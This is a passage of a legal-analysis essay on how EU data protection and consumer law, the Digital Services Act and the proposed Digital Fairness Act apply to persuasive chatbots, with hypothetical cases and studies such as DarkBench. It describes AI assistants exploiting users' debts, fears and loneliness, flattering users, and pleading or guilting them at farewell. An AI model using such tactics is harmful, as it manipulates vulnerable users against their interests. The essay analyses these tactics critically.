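Case E, in which the assistant helps a man by persuading him to take his tablets again, involves the most obviously sensitive data. The assistant uses his blood pressure and medication, so the deployer needs his explicit consent. It also holds health data about his father, who, if he is alive, has not consented. The man would probably consent if asked, so the rule may not stop the assistant from helping him. But these rules are stricter for this assistant than for the one selling loans.

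### Italy's fine on the maker of Replika

The best-known GDPR case about a companion chatbot did not test this reasoning about influence. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the US company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. At that stage the authority was worried about influence, observing that an app designed to affect mood could increase the risks for people who were still growing up or emotionally fragile.

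The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025 for more conventional failings. Luka had not identified a lawful basis for its processing at the time of the 2023 order, and its privacy notice was inadequate. It said that it excluded minors but had no way of checking users' ages, and the checks it introduced later were deficient. The Garante made no finding that Replika had changed what users believed or felt. A company could fix all these faults and still run a companion that exploits its users' loneliness.

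### How companies use chats for advertising

What people tell chatbots is useful to advertisers. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots*, published in November 2024, described Microsoft's plans to base adverts in its Copilot chatbot on the whole conversation, instead of only the latest message as before. OpenAI had said it was not currently interested in putting adverts into ChatGPT, but the campaign group doubted that this would last.

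OpenAI began testing adverts in the United States in February 2026 for adults on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. It says adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers, although a user's chats can influence which adverts appear.

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise content and adverts from 16 December. Someone who chatted about hiking, for example, might see adverts for boots. The company left out the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea at launch. It gave no detailed legal reason, but the 2023 ruling makes such a plan difficult in the EU without consent. The proposed DFA would add further limits on profiled advertising.

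Meta also said that it would not use conversations about religion, politics, health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin or trade union membership to choose adverts. This list is close to the one in Article 9, and it also omits debt.

These companies use chats to choose an advert that appears separately from the reply, whereas in Case A the reply itself promotes the product. The GDPR requires a lawful basis for both uses of personal data, but a user is more likely to notice a labelled advert than a change in the advice.

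### US state privacy laws

About twenty US states have general privacy laws, and most of them let companies process ordinary personal data until the consumer objects. Virginia's law, in force since 2023, is fairly typical. It requires companies to get consent before processing sensitive data, including data that reveals religious beliefs, a health diagnosis or sexual orientation. The law does not count political opinions as sensitive data, so the profile in Case C would probably need no consent in Virginia.

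Virginians can also opt out of targeted advertising and of profiling used for decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects". The wording resembles Article 22, but the statute defines these decisions much more narrowly, as those that provide or deny things such as loans, housing, insurance, jobs or health care. An assistant that persuades a woman to borrow has not itself granted or refused her a loan, so its persuasion seems to fall outside this definition.

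California's law expressly treats inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes or psychological traits. This definition suits chatbots better than one limited to what the person has disclosed. Californians can ask to see these inferences and can limit some uses of sensitive information. The state's new rules on automated decisions, which companies must follow from January 2027, cover areas such as lending and employment but not advertising.

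### How the Digital Omnibus would change the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It is not yet law. Three of its proposed changes to the GDPR are relevant to persuasive chatbots.

The first concerned what counts as personal data. The Commission wanted this to depend more on whether the company holding the data could identify the person. Some data about users might then have fallen outside the GDPR for a company that held it only under a pseudonym. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objected in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the same dataset could then be personal data for one company and not for another. The Council, which represents the member states, has rejected the change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the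 Council's position keeps the present definition and adds standards on pseudonymised data.

Another amendment would create an exception to Article 9 for what the European Commission calls the "residual" processing of sensitive data during the development and operation of an AI system. Companies would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and to remove it. Because the exception covers operation as well as training, it might help a general assistant whose users mention their illnesses without being asked. It should not help a company that sets out to exploit those illnesses, since, according to a Council of the EU paper, the exception should apply only where the company does not aim to process sensitive data. The EDPB and the EDPS, which is the regulator for the EU's own institutions, asked in their joint opinion (2026) for a clearer scope and for safeguards throughout the system's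 life. EDRi objects that sensitive data could remain in AI systems even under the tighter wording of the Council's first draft.

The Commission also wanted to loosen Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026) criticised the redraft for no longer framing the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The two regulators also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. The Council's first draft, in early 2026, dropped the change.

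The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a report for the German site netzpolitik.org, says that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The Council's position would let companies train AI on personal data under legitimate interests, while giving people a right to object. Parliament has not yet agreed its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Two of its committees share responsibility for the proposal, and the privacy group noyb has counted more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules. Negotiations between the institutions can start only after Parliament has agreed its position, so the final text could differ considerably.

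### Does the law govern only the input?

Critics often say that data protection law controls what goes into a system and ignores what the system does to people. Chesterman (2026), in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, argues that the traditional model is about collection, and that regulators should also ask whether a system drew sensitive inferences, whether it needed them, and whether it used them to shape the user's behaviour. EU law already deals with much of the first two questions but is weakest on the third.

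Suppose the deployer in Case A had clearly asked the woman whether it could use her financial information to suggest products, and she had agreed. It would have a lawful basis under Article 6, and Article 9 would not apply because debt is not a special category. Explicit consent would satisfy Article 22 as long as the deployer offered human review. The assistant could then give the same sales pitch, and fairness would be almost the only objection left. The deployer could also stop using her stored data altogether and, judging by the political experiments described earlier, might lose little of its persuasive effect.

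Still, the criticism is too strong when applied to the GDPR's text. The balancing test for legitimate interests takes account of distress, whether Article 22 applies depends on how much a decision affects someone, and fairness covers detrimental and misleading uses of data. The criticism fits enforcement so far better, at least in the two cases above. The TikTok decision was about privacy settings, and the Replika fine was about paperwork and age checks.

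Regulators have a respectable legal argument for using the GDPR's fairness requirement to police influence directly. The GDPR's definition of processing includes the use of data, so an assistant that writes a reply from a stored profile is processing personal data. If the reply exploits a user's known weakness for the company's benefit, it seems odd to call that fair because the user once consented. Consent gives the company a lawful basis, but it doesn't remove the separate duty of fairness.

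The main argument against this approach is that data protection authorities would have to judge the content of conversations. In Case D every statement is accurate, so a regulator who called the answer unfair would have to decide how much of an account of a candidate should be about crime. Fairness under the GDPR would also cover manipulation only where it involved personal data. If a company gave every user the same misleading speech, any violation would be of other laws.

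A narrower version would avoid much of this difficulty. Regulators could begin with companies that give a system a goal contrary to the user's interests and supply it with data about her weaknesses. In Case A, the evidence would be the deployer's instructions and its commission agreement, so nobody would have to assess the quality of the assistant's arguments. Case B would be harder, because no one told the companion to exploit its user's loneliness. Investigators would need the developer's training records and would have to show that rewarding long conversations had produced the behaviour.

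## The "transactional decision" in EU consumer law

EU consumer law applies to an unfair sales pitch whether or not the seller used personal data. The main statute is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD, which every member state has written into its national law. It covers almost every trade and comes closer to a general ban on manipulation than anything in the GDPR. But its purpose is to protect consumers' economic interests, so a company that changes what someone believes breaks these rules only if it is also likely to change what that person does as a customer.

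### The test in order

To use the directive against a chatbot, a regulator has to identify a trader, meaning a person or company acting in the course of business, or anyone acting on their behalf. The chatbot itself cannot be a trader, but its deployer can, as can a lender that pays the deployer to find borrowers.

The trader must have engaged in a commercial practice, which covers any act, omission or communication "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product". The current text, consolidated by the European Union (2026), counts digital services and digital content as products, so a chatbot is a product as well as a way of selling others.

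The practice must also be unfair. A practice is unfair if it is misleading, aggressive, or falls short of professional diligence, the standard of care and honesty that consumers can reasonably expect in that trade. Traders can mislead consumers by making false statements, presenting true ones deceptively, or leaving out information that consumers need, including the fact that a message has a commercial purpose.

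A practice is aggressive if it relies on harassment, coercion or undue influence and is likely to significantly impair the consumer's freedom of choice. Article 2(j) defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without using or threatening force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Under Article 9, courts consider the timing and persistence of the practice, any threatening language, and any obstacles facing a customer who wants to leave. They also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. It could be difficult to prove that a trader in a shop knew of the misfortune, but a chatbot's saved note that a user fears losing her flat would be good evidence.

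Finally, the practice must be likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision that they would not otherwise have taken. Article 2(k) defines a transactional decision as one about "whether, how and on what terms" to buy a product, pay for it, keep it or dispose of it, or to exercise a contractual right over it. Deciding not to act also counts. Under the general ban on practices contrary to professional diligence, the directive calls this effect on the consumer's decision material distortion, a term later adopted in the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

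The regulator does not have to prove that the trader intended to mislead anyone, was negligent or caused a loss. Authorities can require a trader to produce evidence for its factual claims, and can treat the claims as inaccurate if it does not. Annex I lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, and for these nobody has to show an effect on a transactional decision.

### Decisions that lead up to a purchase

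In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the Court of Justice explained how much the last step covers. An Italian supermarket promotion in 2008 advertised a laptop at a reduced price, but a customer who went to the shop in Trento during the promotion found that the laptop was not available. The AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer authority, fined the companies responsible. They appealed, and the Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether false information alone made a practice misleading. The question arose partly because the Italian and German versions of the directive seemed to differ from the English and French ones.

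The Court held that, to breach the directive, a practice that contains false information must also be likely to affect a transactional decision. But it interpreted that term broadly, to include any decision "directly related" to whether to buy, such as the decision to enter the shop. By the same logic, clicking through from a chatbot to a lender's website should count. The ruling therefore helps a regulator who can point to an early step towards a sale, but it also confirms that the directive does not cover a false belief with no such step, because forming a belief is not itself a decision about a product.

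The European Commission took a still broader view in its December 2021 guidance, which treats continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision. The guidance does not bind courts, but the proposed DFA would make this view a rule.

### The Italian chatbot cases

The AGCM has applied a similar idea to chatbots. Since 2025, it has opened at least four consumer cases involving them, all at least partly about hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes generate.

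| Service | What the AGCM objected to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Too little warning about hallucinations | Closed in December 2025. The company promised a permanent warning in Italian, extra warnings in answers on medical, legal and financial questions, and investment in reducing hallucinations. |
| Mistral's Le Chat | Too little warning about hallucinations | Closed in February 2026. The company promised a permanent warning in the chat window and fuller terms of service in Italian. |
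| NOVA AI | Too little warning about hallucinations, and confusion over whether the service was a new AI system or a single interface to other companies' chatbots | Closed in April 2026. The company promised warnings and a clearer description of the service and its prices. |
| Use AI | Unclear terms on trials, renewals, usage limits and hallucinations, and obstacles to the 14-day right of withdrawal | Pending in December 2026. |

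The AGCM announced in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) that it had closed the first three cases without finding an infringement. According to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026), the authority imposed no fines, but a company that breaks its commitments could be fined up to €10 million. The case against Use AI, which sells access to several companies' models through one subscription, became public in November 2026. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust*, the authority has 270 days to finish it.

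The DeepSeek case is the most useful for the question of belief. The service was free, and the AGCM's decision records that the company ran no advertising campaigns in Italy, so there was no obvious purchase for a misleading practice to affect. The AGCM argued that choosing DeepSeek's models over a competitor's was a transactional decision. Without a warning, it said, people would make that choice in the mistaken belief that they could fully rely on the answers. *Delibera 273/25/CONS* (2025), from Italy's communications regulator AGCOM, contains this argument, and AGCOM's *Delibera 307/25/CONS* (2025) shows that the AGCM used it again against Mistral.

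AGCOM declined to give the opinions the AGCM had requested. It considered chatbots a kind of search engine, which would bring the conduct under the DSA, which AGCOM coordinates in Italy. The AGCM replied that a chatbot mostly generates answers from what it learned in training instead of retrieving links, and that the DSA leaves consumer law in place anyway. The AGCM's first argument seems the weaker of the two, since many chatbots now search the web.

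No court has tested the AGCM's argument about free services, because the companies offered commitments instead of fighting the cases. DeepSeek's main defence was that nobody knows how to eliminate hallucinations, which is true but is no reason not to warn people about them. The cases concern only accuracy, and the AGCM did not allege that any of the chatbots had tried to persuade users of anything. A warning that answers may be wrong would do little for the woman in Case A, since an assistant can sell her a bad loan without making a false statement.

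### The average consumer and the individual user

Regulators normally judge a practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". This is a legal standard, not a statistical one, so a court can apply it without a survey. A practice that would mislead only an unusually gullible person is generally lawful.

Critics have long objected that real people are less rational than this. The Court of Justice considered the objection in 2024, in a case that *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) discusses in detail. The Italian bank Compass Banca offered customers a personal loan and, at the same time, an optional insurance policy covering risks unrelated to the loan. The AGCM argued that this presentation led customers to see the two as a single offer, an effect called framing. It had asked for a seven-day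 gap between the two signatures, which the bank thought disproportionate. In 2019 the AGCM fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice, noting that people who ask for loans typically need money quickly.

The Court held that the average consumer can have cognitive biases, which are predictable errors in judgement. But a national court must still find it "duly established" that the practice materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour in the particular circumstances, so a risk of bias is not enough. Offering the loan and the insurance together is not in itself pressure, even if it is likely to create a framing bias, according to the summary in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025). Hinrichs and De Hert call the ruling a cautious update and think the threshold remains rather high.

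The Court did allow authorities to impose a cooling-off period once they have established that a practice is unfair, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well. A cooling-off period could suit chatbots better than a warning. Much of a chatbot's persuasive effect tends to fade, so a borrower who has to wait a week after the conversation before signing might reconsider.

Personalisation raises a problem that Compass Banca did not. Every customer of the bank saw much the same offer, so a court could ask how a typical person would react to it. In a chat, each user reads a different message, which may work only because of something the system knows about that person. A remark about eviction might frighten a tenant who is behind with her rent but leave most people unmoved. If a court applied the average consumer test literally, it would excuse the remark because it was tailored to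 her. The Future of Privacy Forum also says that the average consumer perspective may not help where an AI system sends highly personalised messages designed to manipulate.

The directive partly addresses this problem. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the regulator considers the average member of that group. A separate rule protects people who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could have foreseen the effect on them. That list omits debt and loneliness, and the GDPR's special categories also omit debt. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* notes that the Commission's 2021 guidance also covers personalisation. The guidance suggests that the benchmark for a highly personalised practice could be the single person who received it. That would solve the problem, but it stretches the meaning of "average", and the Court has not endorsed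 it.

It may be better to treat the system, rather than each message, as the practice. The messages differ, but the deployer usually gives the system the same instruction for everyone. A regulator could then ask what an average person is likely to do when an assistant looks for his particular worry and uses it to sell to him. Researchers can measure this in much the same way as in the e-book experiment, and a gap as large as the one they found there would be very clear evidence for a court that wanted distortion "duly established".

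### The five cases

The directive covers Case A. The deployer and probably the lender are traders, the loan is a product, and the woman's decision to borrow is a transactional decision. The easiest argument is that the assistant hid its commercial purpose by presenting a paid recommendation as help. If she was asking for options, Annex I might apply too, because it bans showing search results without disclosing payment for a higher ranking. (The deployer could cite the AGCM's view that chatbots are not search engines, although that was about the DSA.)

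Undue influence is harder to prove in Case A. The assistant knew about the overdue card and the fear of eviction and used both, which closely fits the misfortune factor in Article 9. But the regulator must also show pressure from a position of power. After Compass Banca, describing the loan appealingly would probably not be enough, though repeatedly bringing up eviction until she signed might be. If she wins, national law must offer her a remedy, which can include compensation or an end to the contract.

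In Case B, the companion's user pays nothing, so her claim depends on whether continuing to talk is a transactional decision. The Commission's guidance supports her, and the AGCM's position that choosing a free chatbot counts as one supports her less directly. The text of Article 2(k) is less helpful, because someone who stays in a conversation for another hour has not obviously decided to "retain" a product. Even if she succeeds on this point, the directive protects her economic interests, whereas what she has lost is mostly the company of her friends.

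Case C fails on the central point because a candidate is not a product. The answer would change if the sponsor sold burglar alarms and the assistant used the man's fear of crime and the same false claims about violence to sell him one. The AGCM's argument offers an indirect route, since a user choosing between assistants would want to know that somebody had paid to influence the answers. But the unfair practice would then be hiding the payment from customers, so the deployer could fix it with a prominent disclosure and continue attacking the candidate.

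Case D is weaker still because nobody paid for the answer or has anything to sell through it. The deployer might be liable if it had advertised the assistant as politically balanced, since that would be a false claim about the product. Without such a promise, the directive does not apply to the man's new opinion of the candidate.

Case E seems lawful under the directive, but not because the man's new belief is true. Suppose a pharmacy runs the assistant and makes a sale when he goes back to the tablets. If the assistant explains the risk fairly, it helps him make an informed decision. If it instead brought up his father's stroke every day until he ordered, the pharmacy could be guilty of an aggressive practice, even though he does need the tablets. Now suppose an assistant with nothing to sell had originally convinced him that garlic could replace the tablets. This false belief could kill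 him, but the directive would cover it only through a decision about a product, such as his choice to rely on that assistant. Truth matters when a regulator decides whether a trader misled someone, but a false belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for a breach.

### A subscription chatbot

The best argument for reading "transactional decision" broadly is that beliefs often lead to purchases. A person who comes to think that her phone is unsafe may buy another one. With chatbots the link can be closer, because the company sells the conversation itself, and what users believe about the chatbot affects whether they keep paying. The step from conversation to purchase can also be short. On NOVA AI, free users could use only one model, and those who picked another got a subscription offer instead of an answer, according to AGCOM's *Delibera 80/26/CONS* (2026).

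A man might pay monthly for a chatbot to talk to. If it tells him over several months that it understands him better than his doctor does, and he believes this and keeps paying, he has made a transactional decision, because Article 2(k) covers keeping a product and paying for it. His belief also concerns the product's main characteristics and the results he can expect from it. If the company has no evidence for the claim, the regulator has an ordinary case of misleading advertising, except that the claim was made gradually in private conversations.

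A claim could still succeed if the chatbot changed the belief gradually. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that chatbots with human personalities build trust and can then influence people through conversations that each seem insignificant. These conversations can be assessed together, because a commercial practice can be a whole "course of conduct" and persistence is one of the factors in Article 9. It would be harder to show that the belief was likely to affect the consumer's decision to renew. If the developer had tested which replies kept subscribers from cancelling, the results would be the obvious evidence.

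The argument weakens if the chatbot changes the man's beliefs about something other than the product. Suppose it persuades him that his friends secretly dislike him, and he keeps his subscription because he has nobody else to talk to. Article 6, on misleading statements, does not list a customer's friendships among its elements, so the regulator would have to rely on undue influence or professional diligence instead. Both seem reasonable here, since the company profits from isolation that its product encouraged.

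Now suppose the chatbot persuades him of a conspiracy theory, and he renews his subscription because no one else agrees with him. On the widest reading, the directive would apply here too, because he renews on account of a belief the chatbot gave him and each reply is part of the service he pays for. But a newspaper that flatters its readers' politics also keeps subscribers that way, and hardly anyone thinks consumer authorities should decide whether its editorials are unfair commercial practices. Judges could use the Court's phrase "directly related" to exclude cases like this, and they probably would.

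## Manipulative design, dark patterns and emotional dependence

The UCPD covers a chatbot's influence on a user only if that influence is likely to affect a decision about a product. Legislators have since written rules about how companies design services. The newest rules apply when a chatbot makes its user emotionally dependent, even if she buys nothing. They help most in Case B, where a companion chatbot exploits its user's loneliness to keep her talking.

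### Can a sentence be a dark pattern?

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for website designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a large button for accepting an offer and a faint link for refusing it. Other dark patterns work through words, such as a false claim that a product has almost sold out (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*, 2026). *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the EU's consumer commissioner, Michael McGrath, has pointed to data showing that 97% of popular platforms use dark patterns.

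Chatbots have few buttons that designers could disguise. Users refuse, cancel or leave by typing that they want to, and the chatbot's reply can include pleas to reconsider. Laws on dark patterns usually cover the "interface", so their effect on chatbots depends on whether that word includes a chatbot's messages.

There is a fairly good case that the DSA's rules on deceptive interface design cover what a chatbot says. The DSA defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. Some dark patterns consist entirely of wording, such as a pop-up that lets users decline a discount only by clicking a link that says "No thanks, I like paying full price". The EDPB's guidelines on social media treat emotionally loaded wording as a form of deceptive design. If a reproach in a link counts, it seems odd to exempt the same reproach in a chat window.

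A definition this wide could cover every sentence on a website. A rule about design would then become a rule about speech, and regulators could review anything a chatbot said about politics or medicine. No court seems to have settled the point.

One workable rule would treat a chatbot's sentence as part of the interface when it responds, as a button would, to a user's attempt to leave, refuse, pay, cancel or share data. The rule would cover a companion chatbot telling a user that nobody else understands her when she says goodnight, but not an assistant's account of a candidate's record. Nobody at the company writes the companion's remark, but the company chooses the training and instructions that make it likely, which is a kind of design. The rule would not cover the same remark made in the middle of a conversation.

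### Dark patterns in conversation

In *DarkBench* (2025), Kran and colleagues tried to measure dark patterns in ordinary chatbots. They wrote 660 prompts covering six kinds of behaviour, such as favouring the developer's own products, claiming a friendship the chatbot cannot have, flattering the user's opinions, and quietly changing the meaning of a text when asked to rewrite it. They gave the prompts to 14 models from five companies and had other language models judge the replies.

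The judges found a dark pattern in 48% of the conversations on average, ranging from 30% to 61% across models. Changing the meaning of a text was the most common, at 79%, and flattery the least common, at 13%. The rate of fostering a false sense of friendship, the behaviour closest to Case B, varied widely between models and reached 97% in one of Meta's Llama 3 models.

The researchers wrote the prompts to bring out the behaviour, so these figures do not mean that chatbots manipulate people in half of their conversations. One of the six categories, producing harmful content, is also not a dark pattern in the usual sense, and the developers have since replaced most of the models. The differences between models are more informative, since they suggest that a company's choices affect how often the behaviour appears. A regulator could use a test like this to compare products without reading anybody's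 private conversations.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how six popular companion apps, including Replika and Character.AI, responded to 1,200 user farewells. About two in five replies used one of six manipulative tactics. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or hinted that she would miss something interesting. Others ignored the goodbye or described the character physically holding her back. One of the six apps, Flourish, used none of these tactics, so a company can evidently build a companion without them.

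The team then tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 US adults. Manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times after people said goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the increase better than enjoyment did. Participants recognised some of the tactics, and the clingy or coercive ones made them more likely to say they would abandon the app.

The multiple is large partly because people who receive a polite farewell do very little afterwards. The participants had only just started using the chatbot, so the experiments show little about somebody who has confided in one for a year. The researchers measured how long people stayed, but not whether their beliefs about themselves or their friends changed. The study is therefore good evidence for the first half of Case B, in which the companion keeps its user talking, but it leaves open whether she comes to believe that other people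 would not understand her.

### Why the Digital Services Act misses most chatbots

Article 25 of the DSA forbids providers of online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". The wording isn't limited to purchases, so it could in principle cover a decision about how to vote. Two limits make it much less useful against chatbots.

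Article 25 of the DSA applies only to online platforms, which store information for their users and spread it to the public. A general assistant replies privately to one person, so it does not seem to qualify. A companion app where people publish characters for others to talk to is more likely to qualify, although the DSA exempts small companies from Article 25. The DSA can also cover a chatbot inside a social network, because it covers the network. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok to its service.

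Calling a chatbot a search engine, as Italy's AGCOM does, would not bring it under Article 25, because search engines are a separate category. But it could bring the chatbot under the DSA's requirement that platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to elections and mental health. This duty begins once the Commission designates the service. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, and the Commission said it was examining the figures. By early 2026 it had not designated any stand-alone chatbot.

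The duty to reduce risks may be the more useful tool for regulators. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the DSA. If it designated a chatbot under the DSA, it could similarly examine how its provider rewards long conversations.

Article 25 also excludes practices that the UCPD or the GDPR already covers. A misleading sales pitch falls under consumer law, and a trick to obtain someone's data falls under data protection law. Article 25 is left with influence over decisions that are neither commercial nor about personal data, including many decisions about politics. Consumer law does not cover this influence in Cases C and D, but the assistants in those cases are probably not platforms, so Article 25 probably does not apply to them either.

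### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The proposed DFA would fill much of this gap for commercial services. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the UCPD predates the "data and attention economy". The proposal would replace the UCPD with a regulation that keeps its main rules and applies directly in every member state. It would also add a chapter of specific rules for digital services, but only for commercial practices aimed at consumers.

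Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 3(3) would write into law the Commission's view that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. That would remove one obstacle to a consumer claim in Case B.

Article 5(3) would widen the UCPD's list of what makes a consumer vulnerable. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new list covers disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". An authority could then judge a sales pitch by its likely effect on people who are afraid of losing their homes. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, but the gravity requirement limits it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) points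 out in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that money worries, tiredness, distress or loneliness can change how a person responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer these states and adapt to them. Ordinary loneliness might not be grave enough for Article 5(3), though it is probably the most common such state among companion chatbot users.

Article 10 would prohibit interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Its wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but it would apply to every trader with an online interface, including chatbot companies that are not platforms. It would still be unclear whether a chatbot's words are part of its interface.

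An annex would ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances, so a regulator would not have to prove their effect in each case. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on a leaked draft, lists them. Most concern checkouts and subscriptions, such as hidden renewal terms and pre-ticked boxes. Three might apply to a conversation:

- presenting refusal as the wrong choice
- repeatedly asking users to change a decision they have already made
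- faking a notification that somebody has contacted the user

A companion that pleads each time its user says goodnight comes close to the second. The third arguably fits a companion that sends her a message saying it misses her, though the company could reply that she knows the character is not a person, so nothing in the notification is fake.

The Commission could add to the list without new legislation. This would be useful for chatbots, because the ten items don't seem to have been written with conversation in mind. The Commission could later add manipulative farewells, for example. Sibony and colleagues want the power to cover the whole list of banned practices, including offline ones. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a legal dispute over whether the Commission may extend outright bans in this way, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law to the legislature.

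### Advertising that exploits weakness

Article 12 of the DFA would ban traders from targeting adverts based on profiling at people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, or at anyone if the profiling uses the GDPR's special categories of data. The DSA already has similar rules for online platforms, so Article 12 would mainly extend them to other services, including most chatbots.

Debt is not one of those categories, so Article 12 would not stop the shopping assistant in Case A from using the fact that its user's card is overdue. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. That ban might have stopped the assistant, but the published article does not include it.

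The omission may reflect the difficulty of knowing who is vulnerable. Under Article 12, traders need not process extra personal data to find out whether someone is a minor, and Article 13, on personalised prices, has a similar provision for vulnerable consumers. This is sensible for a shop that knows only a customer's address, but less so for a chatbot whose user has just described her debts, because the deployer already has that information and is using it to sell to her.

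### An off switch for simulated relationships

Article 17 of the DFA, the part closest to Case B, covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for daily visits. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that it also covers certain interactions with AI. According to the leaked draft described by Eastmoney, these are interactions with systems that simulate a personal relationship to encourage people to keep using them. Companies would have to let adults switch such features off. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Digital Fairness Act* that the rule applies to features designed to encourage compulsive use and to those that can reasonably be foreseen to do so. The company behind Case B could therefore not defend itself by saying nobody had intended the result.

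It is less clear what the switch would do in a companion chatbot. Turning off the simulated relationship altogether would turn off the product, which the user can already do by deleting the app. A more useful version would keep the character but stop it from pleading, sending unprompted messages and bringing up the user's loneliness when she wants to leave.

EDRi wanted more than a switch. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), published nine months before the proposal, asked for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default. It also wanted the law to presume addictive design unfair if it uses emotional profiling. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises EDRi, writes that the Commission considered making attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. It rejected this partly because of the disruption to business models and to consumers'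 experience. In its public consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred a choice to opt in. (People who answer such consultations are not a random sample, so the figure shows little about public opinion.)

Domínguez de Olazábal also fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing so tiresome that people blamed the law. A company might argue that a practice cannot be manipulative if users can turn it off. The proposal does not clearly rule out this argument, and the Commission could fix that by adding a sentence.

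Default settings matter more for a companion chatbot than for a video feed. People who scroll too much often know it and may welcome an off switch. The user in Case B has little reason to limit the chatbot, since it is the only one she trusts, and it has already influenced the judgement she would use to decide whether to switch it off.

Other critics think Article 17 goes too far. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology, argues that addictive design is a "made-up category". It notes that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and says the Commission has confused addiction with engagement. It also argues that if a feature is addictive whenever it leads to "excessive" use, the same should apply to books and television.

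ITIF is right that the word sounds more authoritative because of its medical use, and that "excessive" gives a company little guidance on what to change. But a rule that gives adults a switch doesn't require a diagnosis, just as a rule on unwanted phone calls doesn't. The tactics in the farewell study kept people talking without making the conversation more enjoyable, which also offers a way to distinguish manipulation from ordinary engagement. A legal test based on that difference would be narrower than one based on compulsion, and would apply more readily to a companion than to a good novel.

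The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project that follows EU platform law, called in a May policy brief for a blacklist that included addictive practices as well as manipulative and deceptive ones. The proposal bans only some manipulative and deceptive practices outright.

### Fines and timetable

A separate reform of cross-border enforcement, which the Commission proposed alongside the DFA, would let it fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for infringements that affect consumers across much of the EU (Benton, 2026, *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*). In cross-border cases, national law would have to allow fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

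The rules would apply 12 months after the DFA enters into force. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, so companies are unlikely to have to comply before 2028. Eastmoney reports that the German government objected in October 2026, doubting the need for a regulation and preferring to amend the existing consumer directives. Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law already addresses the harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. That argument is weak for a chatbot that is not a platform, is free to use and carries no advertising.

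### Emotional dependence as a legal trigger

Several governments have gone further and written rules for companion chatbots. These rules address the risk that a person will rely on a chatbot for emotional support so heavily that she finds it hard to stop or withdraws from other people, which can happen even if she never buys anything. American legislators acted in large part because of lawsuits that blamed companion chatbots for the deaths of young users.

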